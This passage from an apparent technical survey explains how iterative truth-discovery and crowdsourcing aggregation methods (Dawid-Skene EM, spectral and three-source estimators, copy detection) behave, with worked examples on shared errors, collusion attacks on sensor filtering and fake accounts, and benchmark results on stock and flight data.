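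A fixed point matters in practice only if the loop can reach it. Suppose k's estimated reliability is 1 − ε, slightly below 1. For each item, let L be the probability of the other sources' answers if k is wrong, divided by their probability if k is right. The method's next estimate of k's error rate is about ε times the average of L over all items. If that average is above 1, the reliability estimate moves away from 1, which tends to happen when the other sources contradict k together. If the average is below 1, the estimate returns to 1. For X, Y's agreement makes L tiny on every item, so the estimate goes to 1 within a few rounds. For A, the average is 0.96, so the estimate would also return to 1, but very slowly.

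Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) describe the general problem in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. Every EM round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under the current estimates, but the likelihood can have several peaks. Once the method is climbing one peak, it cannot go back down to reach a higher one, so different starting points can lead to different final answers. Li and Yu write that iterated weighted voting suffers from the same "local optimal trap". Running the method from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood would not recover the truth in the failing example, because the estimates that favour X and Y fit the data far better than the true shares do.

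Gao and Zhou give conditions under which plain EM avoids getting stuck at reliability estimates of 0 or 1. If it starts from their initial estimates, the dataset is large enough, and the workers' true reliabilities are not too close to 0 or 1, then with high probability it gives exactly the same results as their version that keeps every estimate away from 0 and 1. They think this explains why EM usually works well on real crowdsourcing data, where workers' reliabilities tend to be closer to one half. The guarantee requires many more items than workers, so it doesn't cover an example with five sources and ten items.

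### Rounded votes

When the loop rounds each combined answer to yes or no, its answers can become permanent even if no score is near 0 or 1. In the modified example where only item 1 started out wrong, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, but the answers never change because a small shift in the weights does not alter the winner on any item.

Rounding limits the damage in that example. The partial-credit version starts from the same vote, but it takes into account how narrow the wins on items 2 to 4 are. Over four rounds, the probability it gives to the right answer on those items falls from 80% to 60%, then 28%, then 3%. It ends with X and Y determining its answers and gets six right, while the rounded version still has nine right.

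Sinha and colleagues prove that their rounded version of Dawid and Skene's method eventually reaches a set of answers it cannot improve, because no round can lower the measure of fit that the method maximises and there are only finitely many ways to assign answers to the items. On one sentiment dataset, the rounded version stopped after 4 rounds, compared with 26 for the original method. On another, it needed at most 10 rounds, while the original method's answers were still changing after 100.

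The two versions were about equally accurate on the sentiment dataset, at 90.6% and 90.9%. The proof guarantees only that the answers stop changing, so the number of rounds a method takes is not evidence of whether its answers are right.

### Ties and short records

An opening vote can also go wrong because of a random tie-break. With an even number of sources, or more than two possible answers, some items end in a tie, and the usual rule is to pick one of the leading answers at random. Four independent sources, each with reliability 0.7, will split two against two on about 26% of yes/no items. The random choice is wrong on half of these, so about 13% of all items start with a mistake that comes from the tie-break, not from any difference in reliability. Each mistake still raises the scores of the sources that gave the wrong answer and lowers the scores of the others, as the tie over Gandhi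 did in the birthplace example.

On larger datasets, this risk appears to be small. Sinha and colleagues broke ties at random on datasets of 305 to 4,968 items, repeated their tests with different random choices, and got almost the same results each time. With that many items, a source wins about as many random ties as it loses, so the effects on its score largely cancel, which can't happen with only six items.

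A source that has answered only one or two items is a more persistent problem, because adding items it doesn't answer won't lengthen its record. Li and colleagues say that such sources are common and may supply most of the data. With one answer, the agreement score can only be 0 or 1, and with two it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A guesser who answers two yes/no items, each alongside two other guessers, has a 56% chance of a perfect score and a 6% chance of a score of 0. The log-odds weight is infinite in both cases, positive for the perfect score and negative for the 0.

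These weights lock in the opening vote, because even sources that disagreed with it can end up reinforcing it. Suppose a source has answered only one yes/no item. If it agreed with the vote, its weight is strongly positive, and it supports the vote's answer. If it disagreed, its weight is strongly negative, so the system counts its answer as evidence for the opposite, which is again the vote's answer.

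Capping the scores reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With a cap at 0.99, a source with only one answer adds 4.60 to the opening vote's side. A source that has matched 900 of 1,000 combined answers has a weight of 2.20, so two such sources on the other side would still lose. A website that appears once in a database can therefore outweigh two sites with long, good records, even though its score is based on a single answer.

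## When does agreement track accuracy?

The loop compares each source with a combined answer that the source helped to choose. One can also compare the sources directly with one another. If their errors are independent, their agreement rates determine each one's reliability, and no loop is necessary. Most proven guarantees for the loop rely on similar conditions.

### How often two independent sources agree

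Two sources that answer the same yes/no items agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are p and r and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

a = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

of the items. Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2r − 1).

A source's margin, 2p − 1, is the share of items it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A perfect source has a margin of 1, a guesser has 0, and a source that is usually wrong has a negative margin. Similarly, the net agreement of two sources, 2a − 1, is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the sources are independent, their net agreement is the product of their margins.

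How well agreement tracks accuracy therefore depends on the partner's reliability. If the partner has a reliability of 0.9, each extra point of reliability in a source raises their agreement rate by 0.8 points. With a partner at 0.6, the increase is only 0.2 points. Every source agrees half the time with a partner that guesses at random, so that agreement rate gives no information about accuracy. If the partner is right only 40% of the time, better sources agree with it less often than worse ones do.

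### Three sources are enough

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use this identity to find every source's reliability in a single calculation. Suppose sources E, F and G have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so their margins are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Anyone can measure their net agreements from the answers alone. These are 0.32 for E and F, 0.16 for E and G, and 0.08 for F and G. To find E's margin, multiply the two figures that involve E and divide by the one that doesn't:

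(0.32 × 0.16) / 0.08 = 0.64.

The numerator contains E's margin twice and F's and G's margins once each. The division cancels F's and G's margins and leaves the square of E's margin, so E's margin is 0.8 and its reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives squared margins of 0.16 for F and 0.04 for G, so their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6.

Agreement between two sources is not enough to determine how reliable each one is. A net agreement of 0.32 could come from sources with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, or from two sources that both have reliabilities of about 0.78. Hui and Walter's method for two diagnostic tests solves this problem by using a second population.

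With more than three sources, Bonald and Combes score each one using the pair of other sources whose net agreement is furthest from zero. They tested this on 50 simulated workers, of whom one was always right, two were right 77.5% of the time and 47 guessed. Each worker answered about a quarter of the 10,000 items. Majority voting got 44.1% of the items wrong. Their method got 28.4% wrong, the same as a weighted vote using the workers' true reliabilities.

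### What shared errors do to the formula

Now suppose that F and G sometimes make the same mistake, although each is still right as often as before. Independent errors would leave them both wrong on 12% of items. If they are both wrong on 18% instead, their agreement rate rises from 54% to 66%, and their net agreement rises from 0.08 to 0.32. The formula now gives very different results:

| Source | True reliability | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when F and G share errors |
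|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The estimated accuracy of E, the best source, falls, while the estimates for F and G, which share errors, rise. With log-odds weights based on these estimates, F outweighs E and G together by 2.20 to 1.69, so the combined answer always matches F's and is right 70% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right on 78.6% of items, and following E alone would be right on 90%.

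The wrong estimates also fit the data perfectly. If yes and no are equally common, three independent sources with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 would produce every combination of answers exactly as often as E, F and G do. Dawid and Skene's method searches for the reliabilities that make the answers most probable, so with unlimited items from these three sources, its best-fitting solution would be these same wrong estimates.

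### The average source must be right more than half the time

The three-source formula gives the square of a margin, so margins of 0.8 and −0.8 give the same result. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same three net agreements as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In general, reversing every true answer and replacing every reliability p with 1 − p leaves the observed answers equally probable. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes the extreme case of a crowd that is wrong on every item. Its members agree perfectly, and nobody could correct the errors from the answers alone.

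The usual solution is to assume that the average reliability is above one half. Bonald and Combes prove that this assumption is enough to determine every source's reliability when errors are independent and at least three sources are not guessing. Zhang and colleagues reverse all their estimates if the average comes out below chance. Gao and Zhou's proof requires the true average to exceed one half by a margin that shrinks as the data grow. For 10 workers and 1,000 items, the margin is about five percentage points.

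Karger and colleagues also offer a different justification. They define the true answer as whatever most of the crowd would say, so the average worker is right more than half the time by definition. This definition suits questions of taste, but not questions such as a patient's diagnosis, where most of the crowd could be wrong.

Estimates can still be poor when the workers' average accuracy is only slightly above one half. Bonald and Combes simulated two workers who were right 95% of the time, two who were wrong 95% of the time and 46 who were right about 51% of the time. Each answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. Even a weighted vote using the true reliabilities had an error rate of 18.1%. The error rate was 19.2% for the three-source method and 40.4% for ten rounds of EM from a spectral start. Bonald and Combes attributed EM's result to a poor start. When they raised the accuracy of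 the 46 weak workers to about 58%, EM's error rate fell to 12.7%, almost the best possible.

### There must be enough items and enough reports

With few items, a measured agreement rate can be far from the true one. F and G agree on 54% of items when their errors are independent. On a sample of 100 items, their net agreement of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is larger than the net agreement. If they agreed on 52 of the 100 items instead of 54, with the other two figures unchanged, the formula would give E a reliability of 107%. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.01.

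Estimating reliabilities takes many more items when the sources are weak. Bonald and Combes prove a minimum number of items that any method needs to estimate reliabilities to a given accuracy. Halving the margins of the three most informative sources raises this minimum at least sixteenfold, and halving the share of items that each source answers raises it fourfold.

Extra items cannot make up for too few reports on each one. Zhang and colleagues prove that below a certain number of workers, any method gets a fixed share of the answers wrong, even if it knows how reliable each worker is. If every worker is right 55% of the time, their result applies to groups of 12 or fewer.

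Karger and colleagues found the point at which repeated scoring begins to help. They assign ℓ workers to each item and r items to each worker, at random. The quality of the crowd is q, the average of the workers' squared margins. If a share of the workers is always right and the others guess, q equals that share. Their algorithm starts with random weights and then repeats two steps:

1. For each item, add up the answers, multiplied by the workers' current weights. When the total will be used to score a particular worker, leave out that worker's own answer.
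2. For each worker, add up how well their answers match these totals. When the score will be used as a weight on a particular item, leave out that item.

Leaving these terms out means that workers get no credit for agreeing with themselves, which was the source of the guessers' inflated scores in small groups. The algorithm improves on majority voting if

(ℓ − 1) × (r − 1) × q² > 1.

The left-hand side measures how the evidence grows from round to round. In Karger and colleagues' error bound, each round divides part of the remaining noise by this product, so that part shrinks if the product is above 1 and grows if it is below 1. In their simulations with a product below 1, the error rate rose with every round. They advise stopping after one round in that case, which is roughly a majority vote. They saw similar behaviour in other methods, including EM.

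For a crowd in which some workers are always right and the others guess, the smallest number of reports per item that exceeds the threshold is:

| Share of workers who are always right | Each worker answers 10 items | Each worker answers 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 6 |
| 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 |

If one worker in ten were an expert and each worker answered only ten items, all seven datasets that Sinha and colleagues used would be below the threshold, because none had more than ten annotators per item.

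The threshold matched simulations well. With 1,000 items, q = 0.3 and ℓ = r, it predicts that the algorithm will overtake majority voting when ℓ passes 4.3, and the algorithm did so at 5. Karger and colleagues also paid 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at 0.175 and expected the algorithm to overtake majority voting at about five reports per item, but it did so at about eight.

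Above the threshold, the number of reports needed for a given error rate is proportional to 1/q, while majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q² for the worst mix of workers. The exact numbers are much less certain. For a 1% error rate with q at 0.3, Karger and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about 7 reports per item in the worst case, and that 565 are enough for their own method.

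### The start must be close enough to the truth

Dawid and Skene's method can settle on different answers from different starting points, so proofs that it works include a condition on the start. Gao and Zhou begin with their estimate based on how often each worker says yes. They prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers is then at most

e^(−nq/2),

where n is the number of workers and q is again the average squared margin. For 100 workers, of whom 30 are always right and 70 guess, this is about 3 in 10 million. Gao and Zhou also prove that no method can improve on this kind of exponential decrease by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

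The proof requires every worker to label every item, and the number of items must exceed n² log(n²), where n is the number of workers. For 100 workers, that means more than 100,000 items. Yes and no must also differ in frequency, or the initialization fails.

Gao and Zhou also calculate how many experts a majority vote needs when most of the crowd is guessing, a setting where Dawid and Skene's method does better. As the crowd grows, majority voting becomes reliable only if the number of experts, who are always right, grows faster than the square root of the crowd size. In a crowd of 10,000, a majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items with 100 experts and about 46% with 10, close to the 50% error rate of guessing.

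The same theory guarantees nothing if the model of the workers is wrong, as in Gao and Zhou's example with common and rare items. They suggest also estimating each worker's type of expertise, but leave open whether such a method would have any guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues choose starting values for EM with a larger version of the three-source calculation. They divide the workers into three groups, average the answers within each group, and work out the groups' error rates from how often their answers occur together. They then use the groups to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, and start EM from those estimates. If the starting matrices are close enough to the true ones, and there are enough workers and items, a single round of EM gets every answer right with high probability.

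The proof's requirement for "close enough" is strict. If every worker is right 70% of the time, each starting estimate of an error rate must be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. In practice, a rougher start seems to work. Zhang and colleagues also started EM from a majority vote on five real datasets, and each time the final error rate was within about one percentage point of the rate from the spectral start.

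Lu and Zhou show that an algorithm can recover from a worse start when the evidence is better. They analyse Lloyd's algorithm, a clustering method similar to the rounded version of Dawid and Skene's, on noisy points that belong to two groups. Let s be half the distance between the group centres, divided by the noise. With 10,000 points and s at 10, their condition requires a start with fewer than 8% of the points in the wrong group. With s at 50, up to 40% can be wrong, and the algorithm still reaches a very low error rate within 28 rounds. Lu and Zhou use counterexamples to show that the condition is almost necessary, and they extend the analysis to crowdsourcing.

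All of these proofs assume independent errors, but X and Y made identical mistakes. The results therefore would not have covered the failing run with X and Y, even with many more items, although its opening vote got only 30% of its answers wrong.

### More data does not remove shared errors

Adding items brings the measured agreement rate closer to the true agreement rate, but it doesn't correct the error that shared mistakes cause in the reliability estimates. When F and G err independently, their measured net agreement converges to 0.08, and the formula gives the right reliabilities. When they share errors, it converges to 0.32, and the formula gives the wrong ones. With 10,000 items, the standard error is about 0.01 in both cases.

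*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes an automated triage system in which two agents assessed the same 82,332 cases. One was wrong on 19.3% and the other on 19.7%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many. The confidence interval for that ratio is 3.50 to 3.59, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The two agents agreed on 57% of the cases the system got wrong.

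Sources can share errors because they copy one another or, even without any contact, because some items are harder than others. Suppose that every source is right 90% of the time on easy items and guesses on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each source's reliability is then 0.7. Any two sources agree on 82% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall, from which the formula gives an estimated reliability of 0.78.

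Adding sources helps only if the new ones do not make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one item in ten, misleading evidence causes every source to give the wrong answer, and that on the other items each source is independently right 70% of the time. A majority vote of 101 such sources gets almost exactly 10% of its answers wrong, and a million sources would do no better. Estimating the sources' reliability from their agreement rates gives 0.75, while their true reliability is 0.63. A majority vote of 101 independent sources with a reliability of 0.75 would be wrong less than once in a million items.

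Much of the theory leaves out dependence between sources. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), for example, studies what happens as the number of annotators grows without limit, and assumes that their answers are independent given the true label. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) drop that assumption in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They give a case where every judge is right more than half the time, but a method that treats the judges as independent still gets a fixed share of answers wrong, however many judges are added.

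In their construction, the judges' votes cluster strongly when the true answer is yes and only weakly when it is no. Sometimes most judges vote no when the answer is yes. A method that assumes the judges vote independently treats this as overwhelming evidence for no. The best method treats a lopsided vote in either direction as a sign of yes, and its error rate falls to zero as the number of judges grows. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which even a method that is given each judge's exact accuracy chooses the wrong answer with near-certainty.

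Balasubramanian and colleagues show that if the judges' tendency to vote together is the same whichever answer is true, a weighted vote is still the best rule, but its weights must allow for the dependence between the judges. The strength of that dependence is hard to estimate without the true answers.

### Agreement alone cannot reveal shared errors

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain why it is difficult in principle to infer accuracy from agreement. They consider two readers who each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If both readers accept the same single claim, they are either both right or both wrong, and swapping which claim is true turns one case into the other without changing any answer. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that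 nobody can work out the rate of shared mistakes from the answers alone, and that further unlabelled statistics do not help without an assumption about which claims are true.

The answers do reveal a shared error when both readers accept both claims in a pair, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. An observer without the true answers can be certain of only those 6 shared errors, because the other 4 look the same as correct agreement. When Gorbett and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to pairs of language models judging film reviews, it underestimated shared error in most cases.

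A fourth source can show that something is wrong with E, F and G, but not what. Let H have a reliability of 0.8 and make independent errors, while F and G share errors as before. The net agreements are now:

| Pair | Net agreement |
|---|---|
| E and F | 0.32 |
| E and G | 0.16 |
| E and H | 0.48 |
| F and G | 0.32 |
| F and H | 0.24 |
| G and H | 0.12 |

If all four sources were independent, we could split them into two pairs, multiply the pairs' net agreements, and get the same product for every split, because each product would contain each source's margin once. The product is 0.038 for E–F and G–H, and also for E–G and F–H. But it is 0.154 for E–H and F–G, so at least one pair must share errors.

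Two explanations fit these numbers:

| Source | Reliability if F and G share errors | Reliability if E and H share errors |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.65 |

In the second explanation, E and H might both rely on the same reference book, which is right on three-quarters of the items. E gives the book's answer 90% of the time and H 80%. They agree often because they both report the book accurately, so their agreement is only weak evidence that their answers are true. If yes and no are equally common, both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of the four answers, so more items cannot show which explanation is correct.

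On about 14% of items, E and H give one answer while F and G give the other. Which answer is more likely to be right depends on which pair shares errors. If F and G share errors, the odds are 13.5 to 1 that E and H are right. If E and H share errors, the odds are 7.5 to 1 that F and G are right.

To go further, a method has to assume something about which sources depend on each other. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses a statistical model that allows for dependence and can detect strongly dependent classifiers without true labels. If a fifth, independent source were added, the second explanation would need E, H and the new source all to rely on the same flawed reference, while the first would still need only F and G to share errors. A method that assumes dependent groups are small would then correctly identify F and G as the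 dependent group. If E, H and the new source really did rely on the same flawed reference, the method would make the same choice and be wrong, because the sources' answers would be the same in both cases.

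## What happens when sources copy each other or collude?

Sources can share errors by accident, because one copies another, or because somebody controls several of them and wants the combined answer to be wrong. An attacker who knows how the scoring loop works can choose the false reports that exploit it best.

### Three colluding sensors among ten

Rezvani and colleagues designed such an attack on iterative filtering in a 2013 report that became a 2015 journal article. Their attacker controls a few temperature sensors, can see the other sensors' readings, and knows the algorithm, which weights each sensor by the reciprocal of its squared distance from the current estimate.

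In the simpler of the two attacks, eight of ten sensors report between 19.01 and 20.42 degrees, and the two compromised ones report 13.20 and 13.56. The plain average is 18.51, below every honest reading. But the two false readings are furthest from that average, so their weights fall to about 0.4 in the next round, while the honest sensors get weights between 2.7 and 40. The estimate rises to 19.34 and then settles at 19.45.

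The honest sensors average 19.79, so the loop corrects most of the error. The final estimate is effectively the reading of sensor 6, an honest sensor, because its weight ends at 1.0 × 10¹¹ and the next highest is 346. A single honest sensor also dominates the estimate in the eight-sensor run with no attacker.

In the collusion attack, seven honest sensors report an average of 19.90, and two compromised sensors again report 13.20 and 13.56. The attacker calculates the average of these nine readings, 18.45, and makes sensor 10 report that value. Adding a number equal to the average leaves the average unchanged, so the loop starts from 18.45, and sensor 10 is almost no distance from that starting estimate.

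| Round | Estimate | Weight of sensor 10 | Total weight of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.45 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 18.45 | 6.25 × 10⁸ | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18.45 | 1.78 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 |

The estimate stays 1.45 degrees below the honest average. The two sensors with extreme readings have weights of only about 0.04 after the first round, but by then they have already shifted the starting average. The attack needs at least two compromised sensors, one to shift the average and one to report the shifted average. Since a single sensor takes over even without collusion, the attacker only has to choose which one.

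### The repair and its limits

Rezvani and colleagues blame the equal starting weights, which make the first estimate a plain average that an attacker can predict and move. The weighting rule also matters. Of the four existing methods they simulated, the reciprocal rule handled simple outliers best because it quickly reduces the weight of distant readings. For the same reason, it was highly vulnerable to collusion. The linear rule did better against collusion, but its error was still much larger than with no attack.

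Their repair starts the loop from a different point, calculated from the differences between pairs of sensors. Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's at the same moment cancels the true temperature and leaves only the difference between their errors. Averaging this difference over many moments shows how far apart the sensors' constant offsets are. If the sensors' noise is independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their noise variances.

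Three sensors are enough to separate the variances. Suppose the difference between sensors 1 and 2 has a variance of 5, the difference between 1 and 3 has a variance of 10, and the difference between 2 and 3 has a variance of 13. Sensor 1 then has a variance of (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and the other two have variances of 4 and 9. With more sensors, the method uses the variances that best fit all the pairs. It then computes an average that gives precise sensors more weight, and the loop starts from that average.

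Rezvani and colleagues tested this on simulated data because the real datasets had no clear ground truth. They used 20 sensors with 400 readings each and repeated every experiment 200 times. Under the collusion attack, the original algorithm settled on the colluder's readings after about five rounds. The repaired one took about 29 rounds and reached a reasonable estimate, with an error close to its level without an attack.

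The attacker could still shift the results considerably, so Rezvani and colleagues added a check on the shape of each sensor's errors. An honest sensor's errors have many small causes and roughly follow a bell curve, but the errors of a sensor that must report values close to a skewed average do not. The method removes sensors that fail this check and recalculates the answer from the rest. In the simulated collusion attacks, it caught every compromised sensor, and about 97% of the sensors it removed were compromised. They advise against running the loop again after this step, because doing so often makes the estimate worse when only random errors remain.

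The check allows for a constant offset, so an attacker who added bell-shaped noise to a steady false value could pass it. The pairwise method also assumes that the sensors' offsets average out to zero. If every sensor reads one degree too high, comparing them cannot reveal it. Shared noise increased the error of every method, and the new start then brought almost no improvement with the linear rule.

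In *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs*, Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2014) tried a different score, based on how likely the other sensors would have been to produce a given sensor's readings. They report better resistance to collusion, but sensors that stay close to the rest still score higher.

### Copying between websites

Most copying is not part of an attack. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give two examples of false stories that spread from source to source, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

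Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, set out to detect copying from the data alone. In their example, five sources report where five database researchers work:

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
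| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 made a mistake in copying. A majority vote is therefore wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 3 and 4 agree with that vote 100% of the time and source 1 agrees 40% of the time, so the loop would strengthen the copied errors. Even with its damping factor, TruthFinder accepts everything that source 3 claims.

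### Why shared errors are evidence of copying

An item usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Two good sources will often give the same right answer without any contact, but they will rarely make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues turn this into a calculation. For their test on real data, they assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that each item has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. On a single item, this gives:

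| What the two sources report | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Each item multiplies the odds of copying by the ratio in the last column. If the odds start at 1:4, one shared false value raises them to 100:1, while one shared true value raises them only to 1.2:4.

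This contrast depends on having many possible wrong answers. On a yes/no item, two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer, and the ratio for a shared false value falls from 400 to 4.2. The test is therefore much better suited to birthplaces or lists of authors than to yes/no questions.

Shared true values can also cause false alarms. With these settings, 20 matching true values and no disagreements raise the odds of copying from 1:4 to almost 10:1, although two highly accurate independent sources would produce the same pattern. Dong and colleagues' fuller model avoids this by estimating a separate error rate for each source. If both sources are wrong 1% of the time, the 20 matches raise the odds by only 17%.

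The method reduces a suspected copier's vote instead of removing it, because a copier may also add information of its own. Suppose three sources give the same value, and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent. If copiers copy 80% of their values, the three votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

### The test needs to know which answers are false

Detecting copying and finding the right answers depend on each other. If copied errors win the first vote, the system treats them as true. Each copied error then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 instead of 400, so the copiers look like accurate sources that happen to agree.

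Dong and colleagues deal with this by testing for copying before the first vote, when the method doesn't yet know which values are true. At that stage, every pair that agrees often gets a high probability of copying. The probability is 87% for sources 1 and 2, which share only true values, and 99% for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5. After reducing the votes of likely copiers, the method gets four of the five researchers' employers right. The probability for sources 1 and 2 then falls to 18%, while the probabilities for the other three pairs stay high. When the model also weights sources by accuracy, it corrects the remaining error, Carey's employer, in the fourth round.

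The order of the steps matters because voting first would have hidden the evidence. The method can still fail. Dong and colleagues simulated ten independent sources that were wrong 90% of the time, plus nine copiers of one of them. The independent sources rarely agreed with each other, so the copied values came out slightly ahead even after the reduction. The copiers' estimated accuracy then rose, and they gradually dominated the results. Adding more independent sources solved the problem.

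The timing of updates can also suggest copying. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong and colleagues checked 12 websites that list Manhattan restaurants every week from January to March 2009. A site that keeps making the same changes as another site, but later, may be copying it. One site, FoodBuzz, seemed to have copied from several others, including outdated listings. A slow but independent site can produce a similar pattern, so the method also estimates how quickly each site picks up real changes. That estimate depends on knowing when the restaurants actually opened and closed.

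### How much copy detection helps

In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a plain vote. Real data gave a milder result. Dong and colleagues took 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops and checked the author lists of 100 books against their covers:

| Method | Share of author lists right |
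|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Accuracy weights only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Accuracy weights and copy detection | 87% |
| Both, with support from similar lists | 89% |

Accuracy weights helped here even without copy detection, but copy detection on its own helped more. The model identified ten shops that more than ten others had probably copied. A vote among those ten shops was right only 58% of the time, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

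Comparing every pair of sources takes time. The plain vote took 0.2 seconds, copy detection alone took 28 seconds, and copy detection with accuracy weights took about three minutes. Li, Dong and colleagues put the general slowdown at ten to a hundred times in *Scaling up Copy Detection*.

### Building a good score in order to misuse it

An attacker can avoid looking like a copier. Dong and colleagues added falsifiers to a simulation with 25 other sources, five of them independent. All the falsifiers gave the same false value on the target items. On the other items, one falsifier gave its own answers and the rest copied it to varying degrees.

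When the falsifiers copied everything, even 1,000 of them could not change a single answer. Six could change one answer when they copied half of their other values and filled in the rest at random. Four could do so when they copied 80% of the values of a falsifier that was right on every other item. But it took more than 700 of the falsifiers that copied 80% to change five answers, because each additional shared falsehood made the copying easier to detect. Fewer than 100 of those that copied half could change 50 answers.

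Crowdsourcing is vulnerable to the same tactic because one person can control several accounts. Suppose five honest workers each score 0.8, and two fake accounts join them on 100 yes/no items. The fake accounts answer 99 items correctly and lie on one, which all five honest workers answer correctly. The first majority vote rejects the lie, five to two. If the combined answers on the other items are right, the fake accounts now score 0.99 each.

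With log-odds weights, the two fake accounts have a total weight of 9.19, against 6.93 for the five honest workers, so the false answer wins the next round. The fake accounts' agreement scores rise to 1, and each honest worker loses a point for answering correctly. Because the system now counts the false answer as true, it has no record of the fake accounts sharing a mistake. The attacker would need four accounts with the linear weights and six with majority voting.

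### Rules for methods that cannot assume independence

Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, ask which general rules a method should obey, as theorists do for elections. One rule, Monotonicity, requires a claim to become strictly more believable whenever another source supports it. They point out that this is wrong if the new source has agreed to back everything an existing supporter says, because its support adds no information. Their weaker rule requires only that extra support never makes a claim less believable, so a method can ignore the new source.

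Another of their rules, Symmetry, allows rankings to depend only on which sources make which claims, not on the sources' names. A method that obeys it must treat colluders the same as independent sources that happen to give the same answers. Telling the two apart would require outside information, such as who owns each account.

Singleton and Booth also show how a block of identical sources can disable Sums, the method that scores a source by the total belief in its claims. Suppose six accounts post the same 20 invented claims, which nobody else makes. If every other source makes at most ten claims, and every other claim has at most three supporters, the upper limit on the other sources' scores halves in each round. By round 11 it is below one in a thousand, and eventually all the other claims tie at zero. This can happen even if the invented claims concern different items from the real ones.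 It happens because Sums divides all scores by the highest one after each round. Singleton and Booth propose a version that skips this step.

Singleton and Booth prove that in all four methods they studied, including plain voting and both versions of Sums, any claim can overtake any other if enough new sources support it. They consider this reasonable when sources are independent, but it also means that anyone who can create enough accounts can push any claim ahead of the others.

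## How do these methods fare when the truth is later checked?

Theory predicts that the loop will beat a plain vote when sources err independently and may do worse than the vote when they share errors. To test this, researchers run a method without the correct answers and then compare its results with answers they trust. Some take those answers from a reliable real-world source, called a gold standard. This tests the method on real mistakes, but a gold standard usually covers only a small part of the data and can itself be wrong. Others simulate the data, which gives them every correct answer but includes only the kinds of mistakes they built in.

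### Stock and flight websites

For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected data from 55 websites that list stock prices and 38 that list flight times and gates. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean, but the sites gave conflicting values for 70% of the items.

For flights, the gold standard came from three airlines' websites and covered 100 flights chosen at random. For stocks, it was a vote among five well-known financial sites, including Yahoo! Finance and Bloomberg, on 200 stocks. The stock test is weaker because those five sites are also among the 55 sources, so a method scores higher when it agrees with them, whether or not they are right.

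Li and colleagues ran 15 methods in two ways. In the first, each method estimated the sites' reliability with its own loop. In the second, it skipped the loop and used reliabilities measured against the gold standard. The table gives the percentage of items right on one day for majority voting and six of the methods:

| Method | Flights, own estimates | Flights, measured reliabilities | Stocks, own estimates | Stocks, measured reliabilities |
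|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.4 | – | 90.8 | – |
| TruthFinder | 79.3 | 95.7 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
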